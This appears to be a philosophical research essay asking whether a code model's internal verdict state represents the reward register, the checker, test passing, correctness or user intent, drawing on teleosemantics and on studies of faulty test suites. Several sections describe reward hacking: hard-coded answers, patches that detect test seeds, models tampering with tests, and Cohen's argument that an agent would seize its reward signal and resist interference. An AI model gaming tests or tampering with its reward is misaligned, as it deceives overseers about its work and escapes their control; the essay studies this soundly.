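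He nonetheless predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would concede that he was wrong if a system trained in the standard way, given clear choices across varied tasks, chose reward without completing the task more than 70% of the time, and did so by trying to influence the reward signal itself. His main evidence is that models have rarely tampered with their reward even when they could. He admits there is no comparable evidence about reward optimization without tampering, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else. OpenAI has tried to separate such motives by training a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style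 while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite.

Turner distinguishes only between models that aim at the reward signal and models that don't, so he groups a model that hard-codes answers with one that tries to write correct code, although only the first could achieve its goal with a useless program. If he is right, a model's goals are unlikely to have register content, and probably also unlikely to have checker content when achieving the goal would mean deceiving the checker. They could still have test, correctness or intent content.

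## Five candidate contents, and why the reward does not choose among them

Take the request for a median function again, and suppose that the three odd-length tests run `median(xs)` on [3, 1, 2], [5] and [9, 7, 8], with 2, 5 and 8 as the required outputs. Read as a verdict, S could still have register content (the register will hold 1) or checker content (the checker will report success). For this request, the three more distal contents can be stated exactly:

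- *Test content*: the program returns 2, 5 and 8 on the three test lists.
- *Correctness content*: the program returns what the request specifies for every non-empty list of numbers.
- *Intent content*: the program does what the user wanted.

Correctness means agreement with the request as written. This can differ from what the person intended, because people leave out requirements and sometimes ask for things they don't want.

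In the first case below, all five contents are true. Each later case makes one more of them false, starting from the distal end.

| Case | Register | Checker | Tests | Correctness | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program returns the true median, which is what the user wanted | true | true | true | true | true |
| The program returns the true median, but the user needed an item from the list | true | true | true | true | false |
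| The program is `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`, which returns 3 and not 2.5 on [1, 2, 3, 4] | true | true | true | false | false |
| The program returns `xs[0]`, but the checker reports success without running a test | true | true | false | false | false |
| The program returns `xs[0]` and the checker reports failure, but a fault sets the register to 1 | true | false | false | false | false |

In the second case, the user might have a list of house prices and want to show visitors the house in the middle of the market. The average of two prices may not be the price of any house. In the fourth case, the program could have stopped the test run early with the exit code that the checker treats as success. The program returns 3 on [3, 1, 2], so it would have failed if the tests had run. In the last case, the fault could be software that mixes up the results of two programs.

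The five candidates are separate conditions that usually hold together in training. One can be true while those nearer the register are false, although the staircase pattern suggests otherwise. If the person who wrote the tests had mistakenly required 7 for [9, 7, 8], a correct program would fail, so the correctness and intent contents would be true and the other three false. If the user with the house prices wanted the more expensive of the two middle houses whenever there were two, `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` would do what the user wanted but violate the request as written.

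### The argument from agreement

The following argument applies to any two of the five.

1. The update formula uses the reward only as a number for each sampled program.
2. If two candidates are true of exactly the same sampled programs, then a reward for either one would have given every program the same number.
3. With the same starting weights, the same random draws and the same numbers, the first update produces the same weights. The model then writes the same programs in the next round, which get the same numbers, and so on until training ends.
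4. The finished models are therefore identical, including what activates S and what S does.
5. So neither the rewards nor the finished model can settle which of the two candidates S represents.

The second step requires the two candidates to agree only on programs that the model actually wrote. Suppose that whenever the model gets odd-length lists right, it also averages the two middle items of even-length ones. The suite would have accepted the incorrect `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`, but the model never wrote it, so test content and correctness content agree throughout training.

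Some disagreements between passing and correctness also make no difference to training. If all ten programs in a group pass the tests but are wrong, a reward for passing would give all ten the same score, and so would a reward for correctness. The weights don't change when every program in a group gets the same score.

The rewards alone don't settle what S represents, but other facts about a model's history might. Two identical models can have different histories, and teleosemantic theories allow content to depend on history. Suppose one laboratory rewards programs for passing tests, another has infallible reviewers who reward programs for being correct, and the two never happen to disagree. A theory could assign S a different content in each laboratory, but it would have to use some fact besides the rewards, such as which condition explains why the rewarded programs succeeded. In the laboratory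 that uses tests, several conditions could explain this, since the programs passed because they were correct and earned 1 because they passed.

### When the candidates disagree

Suppose the model writes ten programs for the median request. Four are correct, two pass the tests but are wrong about even lists, and four fail. A reward for passing averages 0.6, and a reward for correctness would average 0.4. Under either reward, each program's multiplier in the update formula is its reward minus the average.

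| Programs | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 2 passing but wrong | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 failing | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The test reward reinforces the two wrong programs as strongly as the correct ones. A reward for correctness would have made the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose one internal state occurs before all six passing programs and another occurs only before the four correct ones. Adding up the multipliers of the programs that follow a state gives a rough measure of how strongly training reinforces it. Under the test reward, the total is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 for the state that goes with passing and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for the state that goes with correctness, so training reinforces both but the first more strongly. Under a reward for correctness, the totals would be swapped.

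This batch cannot distinguish test content from checker or register content, because all three agree about all ten programs. Distinguishing them would take a program that stops the test run early, or a fault in the register. Any disagreement that affects the weights would favour the more proximal content, because the update formula uses whatever number the register holds.

But training favours a pattern of behaviour, and that pattern does not by itself determine a content. A frog that snaps at every small dark speck might still represent food and be wrong about some of the specks. Similarly, a state that occurs before all six passing programs might represent correctness and be wrong about two of them. Martínez's arithmetic for the frog also applies here. We can count the two wrong programs as hits for a detector of passing programs or as false alarms for a detector of correct ones, and the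 total reward is six either way. The batch does make the distal reading harder to defend, because on that reading S makes errors that training reinforced.

### How often real tests are wrong

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real test suites accept wrong programs or reject right ones.

Programming contests are the simplest place to measure this. A contest problem states exactly which outputs are right, so correctness and intent rarely differ, and contestants have submitted millions of programs with recorded verdicts. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses such programs to evaluate a test suite by the share of correct programs it accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve both figures by running programs already known to be right or wrong and having a language model revise the tests when they gave the wrong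 verdict. Across about 11 million programs, the improved suites accepted only 89.37% of the correct ones on average and rejected 90.89% of the incorrect ones.

The important figure for training is the share of rewarded programs that are wrong, which also depends on how good the model is. If half of a model's programs are correct, those rates imply that about 9% of the programs that pass are wrong. If only a tenth are correct, the share rises to about 48%. These figures assume that the tests catch a model's mistakes as often as they catch a contestant's. The reward is least reliable on the problems that the model solves least often.

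The recorded verdicts are not a perfect standard of correctness, since they generally come from running tests too. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for programs that pass a dataset's own tests but fail the contest's official ones. They found about 6,000 disputed cases by comparing the verdicts of the CodeContests+ tests with the recorded ones. Their system analyzes a particular program and searches for a valid input that breaks it, such as one large enough to make a number overflow. It also tests the code that judges outputs by giving it wrong answers in the right format and right answers that differ from the reference answer. If that code accepts only the reference answer, it will fail a correct program that gives a different right answer, however good the test inputs are.

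The problems are worse in tasks taken from real software. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task consists of an *issue*, a written report of a software problem, and the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. The model sees the issue but not the tests, and it must submit a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, that passes all of them. Collections like this usually check only that the developers' fix passes and that the original code fails.

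Zhang's team had two language models look for requirements in the tests that a correct patch might not meet. Coding agents then wrote alternative patches that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix on the suspicious point, and ran the tests on them. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected such a patch. Two authors reviewed 45 of the suspicious requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed for 33 of them that neither the issue nor the existing code settled the point. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 55%, but it is clearly large.

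One of these tasks, from the pandas data-analysis library, is to add a warning when people use a deprecated feature. The issue does not give the wording, but a hidden test requires the exact sentence the developers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, all eight patches added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, and four failed only because of the wording. Before any division by the standard deviation, the multipliers were +0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the other six. The gap between the tests and the request therefore made the model more likely to guess a particular sentence. In a task from another project, moto, the tests also required a second feature that was not in the issue. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 fulfilled the request in the issue and earned no reward, and the only attempt that earned one went beyond that request.

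Unanimous groups don't change the weights, so such errors matter more on some tasks than on others. In a training set of 512 unrepaired tasks, 19.5% of the groups that changed the weights came from tasks that had a faulty test but that the model sometimes solved before training. Only 0.9% came from faulty tasks that it never solved. Together, tasks whose tests reject some correct patches produced about a fifth of these groups.

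The tests also accepted many wrong patches. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, Zhang and colleagues counted 26.1% as wrong and could not decide about another 37.3%. They counted a patch as wrong only if both language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before, so the count excludes patches that only partly solve the reported problem. However, when the two human reviewers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were.

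The team then added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong patches, and trained a model on the stricter suites. In the batch of ten, this would turn some of the +0.4s for wrong programs negative. Yet in the two runs they compared, the model passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them would have. The model was small and trained for only 80 steps, but the result shows that tests and correctness can disagree often with little effect on what a model learns.

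*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports lower rates, using a different standard of error. One of the datasets, SWE-smith, contains 5,016 records of agents at work, each kept because the agent's patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes. Of the patches, 60.7% behaved differently on at least one input, but many of the differences were harmless. On cases the issue describes, 19.4% behaved differently, and a language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. The equivalent figures for two other datasets were 5.4% and 2.3%. Rajan counted failures to do what the issue describes, while Zhang's team counted damage to things that already worked, so each figure leaves out much of what the other measures.

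Some of the wrong patches in the SWE-smith data resemble hard-coding. One made an exception for the exact path a test checks. Another checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. But in 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix. Those patches would have been marked wrong if the reference fix were the standard of correctness.

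How often a test suite accepts wrong programs also depends on which model writes them. Rajan asked language models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both had seen part of the real fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, the newer model succeeded on 32.0%. Tests that a weak model passes only with correct programs can therefore accept wrong programs from a stronger model.

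The written request can also differ from what anyone wanted. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that every way of checking a program is "only a proxy for human intent". It treats whether the instructions express the intended task and whether the tests match the instructions as separate questions. The first roughly corresponds to the gap between intent and correctness, and the second to the gap between correctness and the tests. In the tasks it examined, some instructions referred to private conversations that the model could not read, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo.

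At the proximal end, a model can interfere with the tests or the checker. The Qwen Team found that one of its models tampered with the tests in 3.69% of its attempts at training tasks, and with the software that runs them in 8.25%. Tampering did not seem to help. The model passed 47% of the time when it tampered with the tests and 41% when it tampered with the software, against 60% overall. The team had already closed some of the easier loopholes, and the model may have tampered mostly on hard tasks. But as long as attempts like these usually fail, training does little to favor checker content over test content.

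### An agent that cannot tell what its reward is about

Two arguments from AI safety research have a similar structure. Neither is about what gives a state its content, so applying them to S extends both.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives rewards and has to work out what they are for. It argues that the agent can always conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied us, because "no observation can refute that".

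In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the number, software reads it from the picture, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as the number on the box or as the number in the camera's picture. The two have always matched, so both explanations fit the past equally well. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model and the second the proximal model, and says he took the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content.

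The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model but is consistent with the proximal one. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control the camera's input, and a sufficiently capable agent would prevent anyone from interfering.

An incorrect program that passes the tests does what the piece of paper does. It separates what we care about from what the learning process receives, and the reward depends on the latter. But refuting a hypothesis is different from ruling out a content. Under the distal model, the reward always equals the number on the box, so a single exception shows that the model is false. A state can be wrong many times and keep its content, since otherwise nothing could misrepresent. The agent in Cohen's example can also already think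 about boxes and cameras, and lacks only evidence about which one determines the reward. With S, the question is what makes it represent one thing and not another, and more evidence might not help.

Cohen's conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do, and it has to see the value of testing them. Testing them must have little downside, and the agent must be able to seize control of its reward and outwit anyone who tries to stop it. It also must not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen thinks this last assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler idea than "I get reward when a computer on planet Earth registers a win", so the agent would never test the second. A code model is less likely to have this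 protection, because it needs to know about tests and checkers anyway.

One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent some examples with the paper in place and telling it that those rewards do not count. Cohen answers that a more complicated proximal model can still fit this correction. If a button marks the rewards that don't count, the agent can conclude that its reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody has pressed the button. Similarly, stricter tests can rule out "passes the old tests" as a description of what earns reward, but they can't rule out "passes the new tests".

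The argument fits ordinary training on tests less well in one respect, because the code model never observes its reward. Responding to Turner's essay in the interview, Cohen says that any agent that must learn during a task what counts as success has to treat some observation as evidence of it, and that the agent could interfere with that observation. His response applies better to a coding agent that reads test reports while it works than to a model that writes one program and stops.

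Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives a simpler version of the problem. Someone presses a button whenever they see an apricot on a plate, and the button gives an agent its reward. If nothing else can get the button pressed, learning to get reward is the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate. Once the agent can make convincing fake apricots or press the button itself, it can get the reward without providing an apricot. *Environmental goals* suggests a test in which the agent first learns with a restricted range of actions and is then given easier ways to earn the reward. The argument from agreement applies to the restricted stage, because nothing that happens in it could show which of the two goals the agent has learned.

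### Motives that earn the same reward

The second argument comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris. They consider which motives a coding agent would end up with if its reward were the number of tests passed plus a score from a *reward model*, a network that rates the agent's work. They draw a graph of the causes and effects of the agent's actions. Passing tests and getting a good score both cause reward, reward increases the influence of whatever patterns of thought produced the actions, and that influence has effects of its own after training.

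We can then place a motive anywhere on the graph. An agent might want reward itself, or something it can get only by keeping its influence after training, such as long-term power. It might also have a mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model. If the mixture is right and the agents are skilled enough, they would all behave the same way during training and earn the maximum reward, so selection by reward could not favor one over another.

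The graph also allows candidates beyond these five. Suppose a log file keeps a copy of each reward, and the agent wants the number in the log to be high. The training algorithm doesn't read the log, so editing it would not increase the reward. But if the agent cannot edit the log, its best way to raise the logged number is to pass the tests, which also raises the reward. Training would then reinforce the agent's interest in the log. By the same reasoning, S could represent that the log will show success. This content lies on a side branch of the causal chain, so calling it more proximal or more distal than the others would not help to exclude it.

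Mallen and Shlegeris make a similar point about disagreement. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests will earn less than one that also satisfies the faulty ones. They conclude that the motives developers intend are usually not the ones that earn the most. This does not show that training will eliminate those motives, because training does not push behaviour all the way to the maximum reward, and models start with tendencies from their earlier training on text. Many current models probably finish training without discovering some of the tricks that would have earned them more, so no disagreement arose over those tricks.

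Mallen and Shlegeris describe motives only to predict behaviour, and say they are not claiming that the network contains any mechanism structured like a motive or a belief. Their result is about which actions a motive would lead to, so someone could accept it and still deny that S has any content.

They do, however, raise a possibility that weakens the case for proximal content. Suppose that an agent wants to do what its developers want, and loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make it want to pass tests by any means. But training might instead leave its goal unchanged and lead it to believe that the developers want hard-coded answers. Its goal would still have intent content, but it would be mistaken about what the developers wanted. Both agents would hard-code the answer to the next faulty test. They might behave differently only if someone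 convinced them that the developers did not want hard-coded answers.

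## Answers from what the model's states respond to

Two agents that hard-code the same answer could have states with different contents, and neither their rewards nor their behaviour would reveal it. The difference might lie in which inputs trigger the states. Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Peter Schulte hold, roughly, that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or responding to. Their theories fit S better if it is a verdict than if it is a goal, because a goal need not respond to the thing it is about. For example, a wish for rain isn't a response to rain.

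"Proximal" can also describe causes near the sense organs. For a code model, which has no sense organs, the equivalent is the text of the prompt and of its own program. Because "proximal" already refers here to contents near the reward register, it is clearer to call these inputs "the text".

### Dretske's open list of routes

Dretske thought that if a creature has only one way of detecting something, as the bacterium with its magnets does, there is no principled way to choose whether its internal state represents the remote thing or the nearer stimulus. In 1986 he proposed that learning could settle the choice. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates the proposal with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, either of which is enough to produce a state R in the rat. R can't be about just the look of the snake, because it is equally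 about the sound. It could still be about "the look or the sound". But if the rat can also learn to associate new stimuli with R, such as the snake's smell, the list of stimuli has no fixed end. The snake is then the only candidate for R's content that doesn't change whenever the rat learns a new association.

If the median function were the only task in training, S would have a short, fixed list, because "returns 2, 5 and 8 on these three lists" would describe every program that earned a reward. Real training covers many tasks. Suppose S, or something similar enough to count as the same state, precedes submission in all of them. A content made from particular inputs and outputs would then have to be "the request is for a median and the program returns 2, 5 and 8 on these lists, or the request is for a date parser and the program returns these dates for those strings, or...", with another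 clause for every new task. Dretske's argument seems to exclude this content for the same reason it excludes "the look or the sound".

The argument doesn't exclude the content "the program will pass whatever tests its task has", because that contains no list. It doesn't exclude content about the register or the checker either. Separate routes lead from the snake through the rat's eyes, ears and nose, and they meet again only in R. The code model's routes run through different requests, programs and tests, but they meet outside the model, at a report of success and a stored 1. That report and the stored 1 vary least over thousands of tasks. Correctness also stays the same, but more abstractly, since a correct median function and a correct date parser behave nothing alike. If a state's content is whatever stays constant as the routes multiply, the register qualifies at least as well as correctness.

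On Dretske's account, S can indicate the number in the register even though that number comes after S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed a state to indicate something that did not cause it when the two have a common cause. The program is a common cause of S and of the number that the register later holds.

The answer depends on how strictly indication is defined. In the earlier batch of ten programs, one state occurred before all six programs that passed, and four of those were correct. Given that state, the probability of passing was 1 and the probability of being correct was about 0.67. If indication requires a probability of 1, the state indicated passing, the report and the stored number, but not correctness. It then couldn't acquire the function of indicating correctness, because a process can't select a state for something the state never does.

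A weaker definition allows correctness as a possible content again, but it also allows other properties that correlate with reward. Reinforcement learning is sensitive only to such correlations, as Buckner (2022) notes in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, and rival contents such as "fly" and "small dark speck" all correlate with reward to some extent. Buckner argues that Dretske's theory therefore has difficulty providing both determinate contents and realistic errors. The strict definition gives a determinate answer but allows no errors during learning, when animals make many.

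The weaker definition also needs a standard of reliability. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, imagines a retired behaviourist who trains pigeons to press the neighbours' doorbells. With more trained pigeons, a ringing bell becomes a worse sign that a person is at the door. But the point at which it stops being a sign depends on how much someone wants visitors, and a theory meant to explain content can't rely on what people want.

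Slater also cites an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla showing that a reliable signal is not enough for learning. Two groups of rats got a shock every time they heard a certain tone, but one group also got shocks without the tone. The tone did not come to disrupt that group's behaviour, even though it predicted a shock perfectly. Similarly, when every program in a group of programs passes its tests, training leaves the weights unchanged, however well S predicted the passes.

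In 1987, the philosopher Barry Loewer raised another doubt about Dretske's proposal. A creature stops learning when it dies, so the list of stimuli it learned to use is then closed. Dretske might appeal to the stimuli it could have learned to use, but Loewer thought it unclear whether the theory could be stated in those terms. A code model's list closes when its developers stop training it. The list for DeepSeek's R1-Zero would have at most 332,800 entries, one for each question in its training.

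Garson thinks it is a mistake to derive a content from the list. Content is supposed to depend on function, and the rat has a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever stimuli its learning recruits, but none whose function is to produce R in response to the items on a finite list. This seems a good answer to Loewer, since a list can stop growing without becoming part of any mechanism's function.

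But the answer makes the content depend on what the learning process recruits stimuli for, and that may count against the view that S represents correctness. The update formula strengthens the model's tendency to enter S in response to features of the text that go with a stored 1, and in that sense it recruits signs of a stored 1. One could argue in the same way that conditioning recruits signs of whatever triggers learning in the rat, such as pain, but hardly anyone would conclude that R represents the rat's own pain. So either this argument for register content proves too much, or Dretske's proposal never ruled out pain as the content of R.

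By 1988, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general condition on content. That requirement would have implied that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything. He still required learning for content that explains behaviour, which is the kind that matters for S if S leads the model to submit its program.

### Neander's two clauses

Neander replaces indication with causation. In her terminology, a system *responds* to something when that thing causes it to do something. If selection favoured a visual system partly because red things caused it to enter a certain state, the system has the function of responding to red in that way, and the state represents red.

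To deal with the distality problem, Neander adds a second clause. Let R be a representation, C a remote cause of it and P a nearer one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her definition, R has the content "C is present" and not "P is present" if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection favoured it for producing R in response to both C and P, it favoured the response to P because this was a means to responding to C, and not the other way round.

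Neander intended this definition only for sensory and perceptual states. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she did not set out to explain the contents of thoughts, beliefs and desires. A model that reads over its own program is doing something a little like perceiving, but that resemblance is weak grounds for calling S a perceptual state.

The first clause depends on which property of a thing causes the response. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Neander's test. An event causes R by being D rather than Q if R would still have occurred had the event been D but not Q, and would not have occurred had it been Q but not D. A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise past a toad activates the same neurons as a worm does, while food of the wrong shape leaves them inactive. So the neurons respond to a small, elongated thing moving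 along its length, and not to food. Toads cannot see nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no toad ever had. The frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing" for the same reason.

This reasoning rules out register content for S, because the reward for a program always comes after S. Earlier rewards shaped the weights, but that makes them what Dretske called *structuring causes* of S, and a response function concerns *triggering causes*. When a car starts, turning the key is the triggering cause, and the engine's design is a structuring cause because it explains why turning the key starts the car.

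| Candidate | Could it help trigger S before submission? |
|---|---|
| Register | No, because the number comes later |
| Checker | No, unless an agent has run the tests and read a report |
| Tests | Only if the model can see the tests or has learned what such tests are usually like |
| Correctness | Yes in principle, because the model has both the request and the program |
| Intent | Only as far as the prompt reveals it |

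On this approach, correctness is a more plausible candidate for what the model's states represent than nutritional value is for the frog's. The frog can't see the nutrients inside the fly, but the model has the text of both the request and the program. The request determines what the median function should do with a list of even length, and the program determines what it actually does. A model that could work this out would be sensitive to correctness itself. A less capable one might be sensitive only to whether the program sorts the list and returns an item from the middle.

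We can distinguish the two with Neander's test. The incorrect program `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` activates S. A correct but unusual program could repeatedly delete the smallest and largest items until one or two remain, then average what is left. If this program doesn't activate S, then S responds to familiar features of the text and not to correctness. Its content would be something like "the program sorts the list and takes the middle item", which is not one of the five candidates but is true of the incorrect program.

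However, that content suits only one kind of request. If S also occurs before the model submits date parsers and web pages, its trigger must be more general, perhaps "every part of the request has a matching step in the program". The trigger gets closer to correctness as S occurs in more kinds of task and fewer wrong programs activate it.

The second clause is harder to apply. In vision, light from an object reaches the eye, and selection favoured responding to the light as a means to responding to the object. With code, means and ends can be ordered in two ways. In the training loop, correctness is a means to passing, and passing is a means to a stored 1. In the developers' plan, storing a 1 is a means to reinforcing passing, which is a means to getting correct programs. The first ordering seems to favour register content, and the second seems to favour correctness or intent content.

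Neander's theory rules out the second ordering because her definition concerns why selection favoured a system, not what the developers had in mind. That leaves the training loop, but it doesn't give S register content either. The second clause only ranks things that already satisfy the first, and neither the report nor the stored number does, because neither caused S.

Neander's theory can, however, rank correctness against a property easily confused with it, that of being a program that would pass, which a program has before anyone runs it. Suppose that the test suites used in training regularly omit awkward inputs, and that S comes to occur for programs that handle only the ordinary ones. S has then become sensitive to what passes. Responding to correct programs helped because they tend to pass, but the benefit of responding to passing programs did not come from their tendency to be correct.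 On this reading of "means", S would have something close to test content. If S never became sensitive to the difference between correct programs and programs that would pass, the theory would give it correctness content or content about features of the text.

When a coding agent runs tests and reads the results, the theory gives more support to the view that the agent's state represents correctness. A fault in the program causes a test to fail, the failure causes a report, and the report triggers the state. This chain resembles the one in vision. Selection favoured responding to the report as a means of responding to the program's faults, so the theory's second clause moves the state's content from the report towards the program. If the agent's reward depends on other tests that it can't see, their results still come too late to cause the state.

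Several philosophers doubt that the second clause works even for animals. Carolyn Price and Artiga have questioned whether it is consistent with Neander's basic idea. Schulte, as Garson reports, imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. Potassium causes the colour and the colour causes the toad's state, so the second clause implies that the state means "potassium-rich". But Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible properties, not hidden ones.

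Correctness can't become the content of S in quite this way. Suppose S responds to tidy variable names and careful comments, which often accompany correct code. These features differ from the insects' red because a program's correctness doesn't cause them. At most, the features and the correctness both result from how the model wrote the program.

Another objection to Neander's causal requirement would give more support to the view that S represents correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Todd Ganson that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that are statistically but not causally related to it. If the resulting states represent distance, as they seem to, the requirement is too strong. Tidy names and careful comments might then be cues by which S represents correctness, though they might equally be cues by which it represents passing the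 tests.

*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) drops the causal requirement and holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with. The toad's neurons therefore represent both "worm-shaped" and "prey". Collier thinks this is an advantage because the two contents explain different things. Toads try to catch the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which is distasteful and not part of their prey. "Worm-shaped" explains how the toad's visual circuit comes to respond to this worm, and "prey" explains why toads have a circuit that responds to such shapes.

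S could likewise have two contents: "sorts the list and takes the middle item", which would explain how the model reached its verdict, and "correct", which would explain why it made sense to submit. But S also covaries with passing tests, reports of success and stored 1s, and each of these could explain why it made sense to submit. Collier argues for the second kind of content on the grounds that it shows why behaviour is appropriate. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we infer that they expect rain, because we know what umbrellas are for and that taking one is appropriate only if it will rain. To make the same inference about S, we would need to know what submitting is for, and the five candidates differ on that.

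### Schulte's constancy mechanisms

Schulte keeps Neander's first clause but replaces the second. In a 2018 paper he argued that perceptual states represent things beyond the retina because they are produced by *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a state steady while the stimulation of the senses varies. His example is again the toad, whose neurons respond in the same way to an object one centimetre high whether it is far away, with an image on the retina 2 degrees high, or close, with an image 32 degrees high. The object is present every time, although the pattern on the retina changes.

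Schulte adds a *naturalness condition* to rule out the answer that the neurons represent "this retinal pattern or that one or that one". Under this condition, a state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes. Schulte's *immediacy condition* adds that if several causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearest one. The state of the potassium-eating insects therefore represents "red" rather than "potassium-rich".

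The obvious counterpart in a code model would be a state that stays the same for equivalent programs written in different ways. Here is a correct median function:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[n//2] + s[(n-1)//2]) / 2
```

The program that keeps deleting the smallest and largest items does the same thing but looks quite different. Changing `(n-1)//2` to `n//2` barely alters the text, but the function then returns 3 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. A state that grouped the two correct programs together and excluded the near-copy would show the relevant kind of constancy. A state that only stayed the same when variables were renamed would show a much weaker form. Experiments that probe networks for information about what programs do can test whether real models have such states.

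Such a state would track what the program does, which is not enough to track correctness. Whether a program is correct also depends on the request, so the state would have to stay the same when the request is reworded, for example from "return the median" to "return the middle value, or the average of the two middle values". Even then, this consistency would not show whether the state represents that the program is correct or that it would pass the tests, because two programs that return the same outputs for every input get the same result from any test that looks only at outputs.

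Balthazar points out that Schulte needs more than a capacity for constancy, because the creature's ancestors must also have used that capacity during selection. If lighting conditions had never varied, the same colour would always have come with the same pattern of light, and nothing in the history would favour the colour over the light. This could easily happen with code. If a model wrote nearly every median function the same way during training, the familiar text would have been present nearly every time, even if S could have coped with unfamiliar programs.

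Balthazar's main objection applies even if conditions did vary. It uses a simple model of colour constancy, which is seeing the same colours in different light. A white surface that reflects all the light falling on it lies next to a grey surface that reflects half. In light of intensity 6, the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the grey. When the light dims to 3, it receives 3 and 1.5. If a visual system treats the brightest region as white and judges the other in proportion, it will see the same colours both times. But it does so by relying on a relation in the incoming light that also stayed the same, since one region was twice as bright as the other both times. This relation is proximal, and it was present whenever the white surface caused the experience, so responding to it is as much the system's function as responding to the white surface.

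The relation does not always match the colour. If the light has an intensity of 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye receives 3 units from the white and 4.5 from the grey, so the system represents the grey surface as white. Balthazar chose a very crude mechanism, but argues that more realistic ones also achieve constancy by using complex features of the incoming light.

The network computes S from text, so any constancy in S must likewise come from some pattern in the text, however abstract. In vision, the light is separate from the surface, but a pattern in the text need not be separate from what the program does. If every possible correct median function had a pattern that nothing else had, then having the pattern would amount to being a correct median function. Balthazar's objection has force when the pattern falls short of this, for example by also covering the incorrect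 `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`.

In that case, treating correctness as the state's content raises a further problem. Schulte's argument requires the remote cause to be present in all normal situations, meaning the kind that led selection to favour the system. But in the batch of ten, two of the six programs that training reinforced were wrong. Correctness was therefore missing from a third of the situations that strengthened the state, whereas the program would pass the tests in all of them. To keep correctness as the content, Schulte would need a reason to call those two cases abnormal, and the reward doesn't provide one.

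Naturalness might decide the matter. Schulte might say that the colour of a surface is a more natural property than a relation between regions of light. Balthazar replies that the physical causes of colour are relational too. An electron absorbs light of a certain energy only if the gap between its energy level and a vacant one equals that energy. One could instead identify the colour with the surface's general disposition to reflect light, but many different physical structures produce that disposition. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis held that such *multiply realised* properties are relatively unnatural, but Jerry Fodor disagreed.

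Naturalness doesn't seem to favour correctness over passing tests, because both properties take very different forms from task to task. What makes a median function correct has almost nothing to do with what makes a date parser correct, and the same is true of what would make each pass its tests. Naturalness does count against long lists of inputs and arbitrary patterns in the text as what a state represents.

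Garson's other objection to the naturalness condition is that Schulte adds it only to get the right answer. Dretske's appeal to learning needs no such addition, because some animals can in fact keep recruiting new stimuli. Garson also argues that constancy mechanisms are a special case of a mechanism Dretske had already described, which turns many different inputs into one internal state. Dretske's version covers states that several senses can produce, like the rat's state R, whereas the standard examples of constancy involve one sense at a time. Schulte's argument for constancy would support the broader version equally well. Schulte could reply that he only wanted to explain perception, but Garson thinks the more general theory is better if it explains both. Finally, Garson says the potassium case is about which of the insect's properties the toad's state represents, not about distality,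 since everyone agrees that the state is about the insect.

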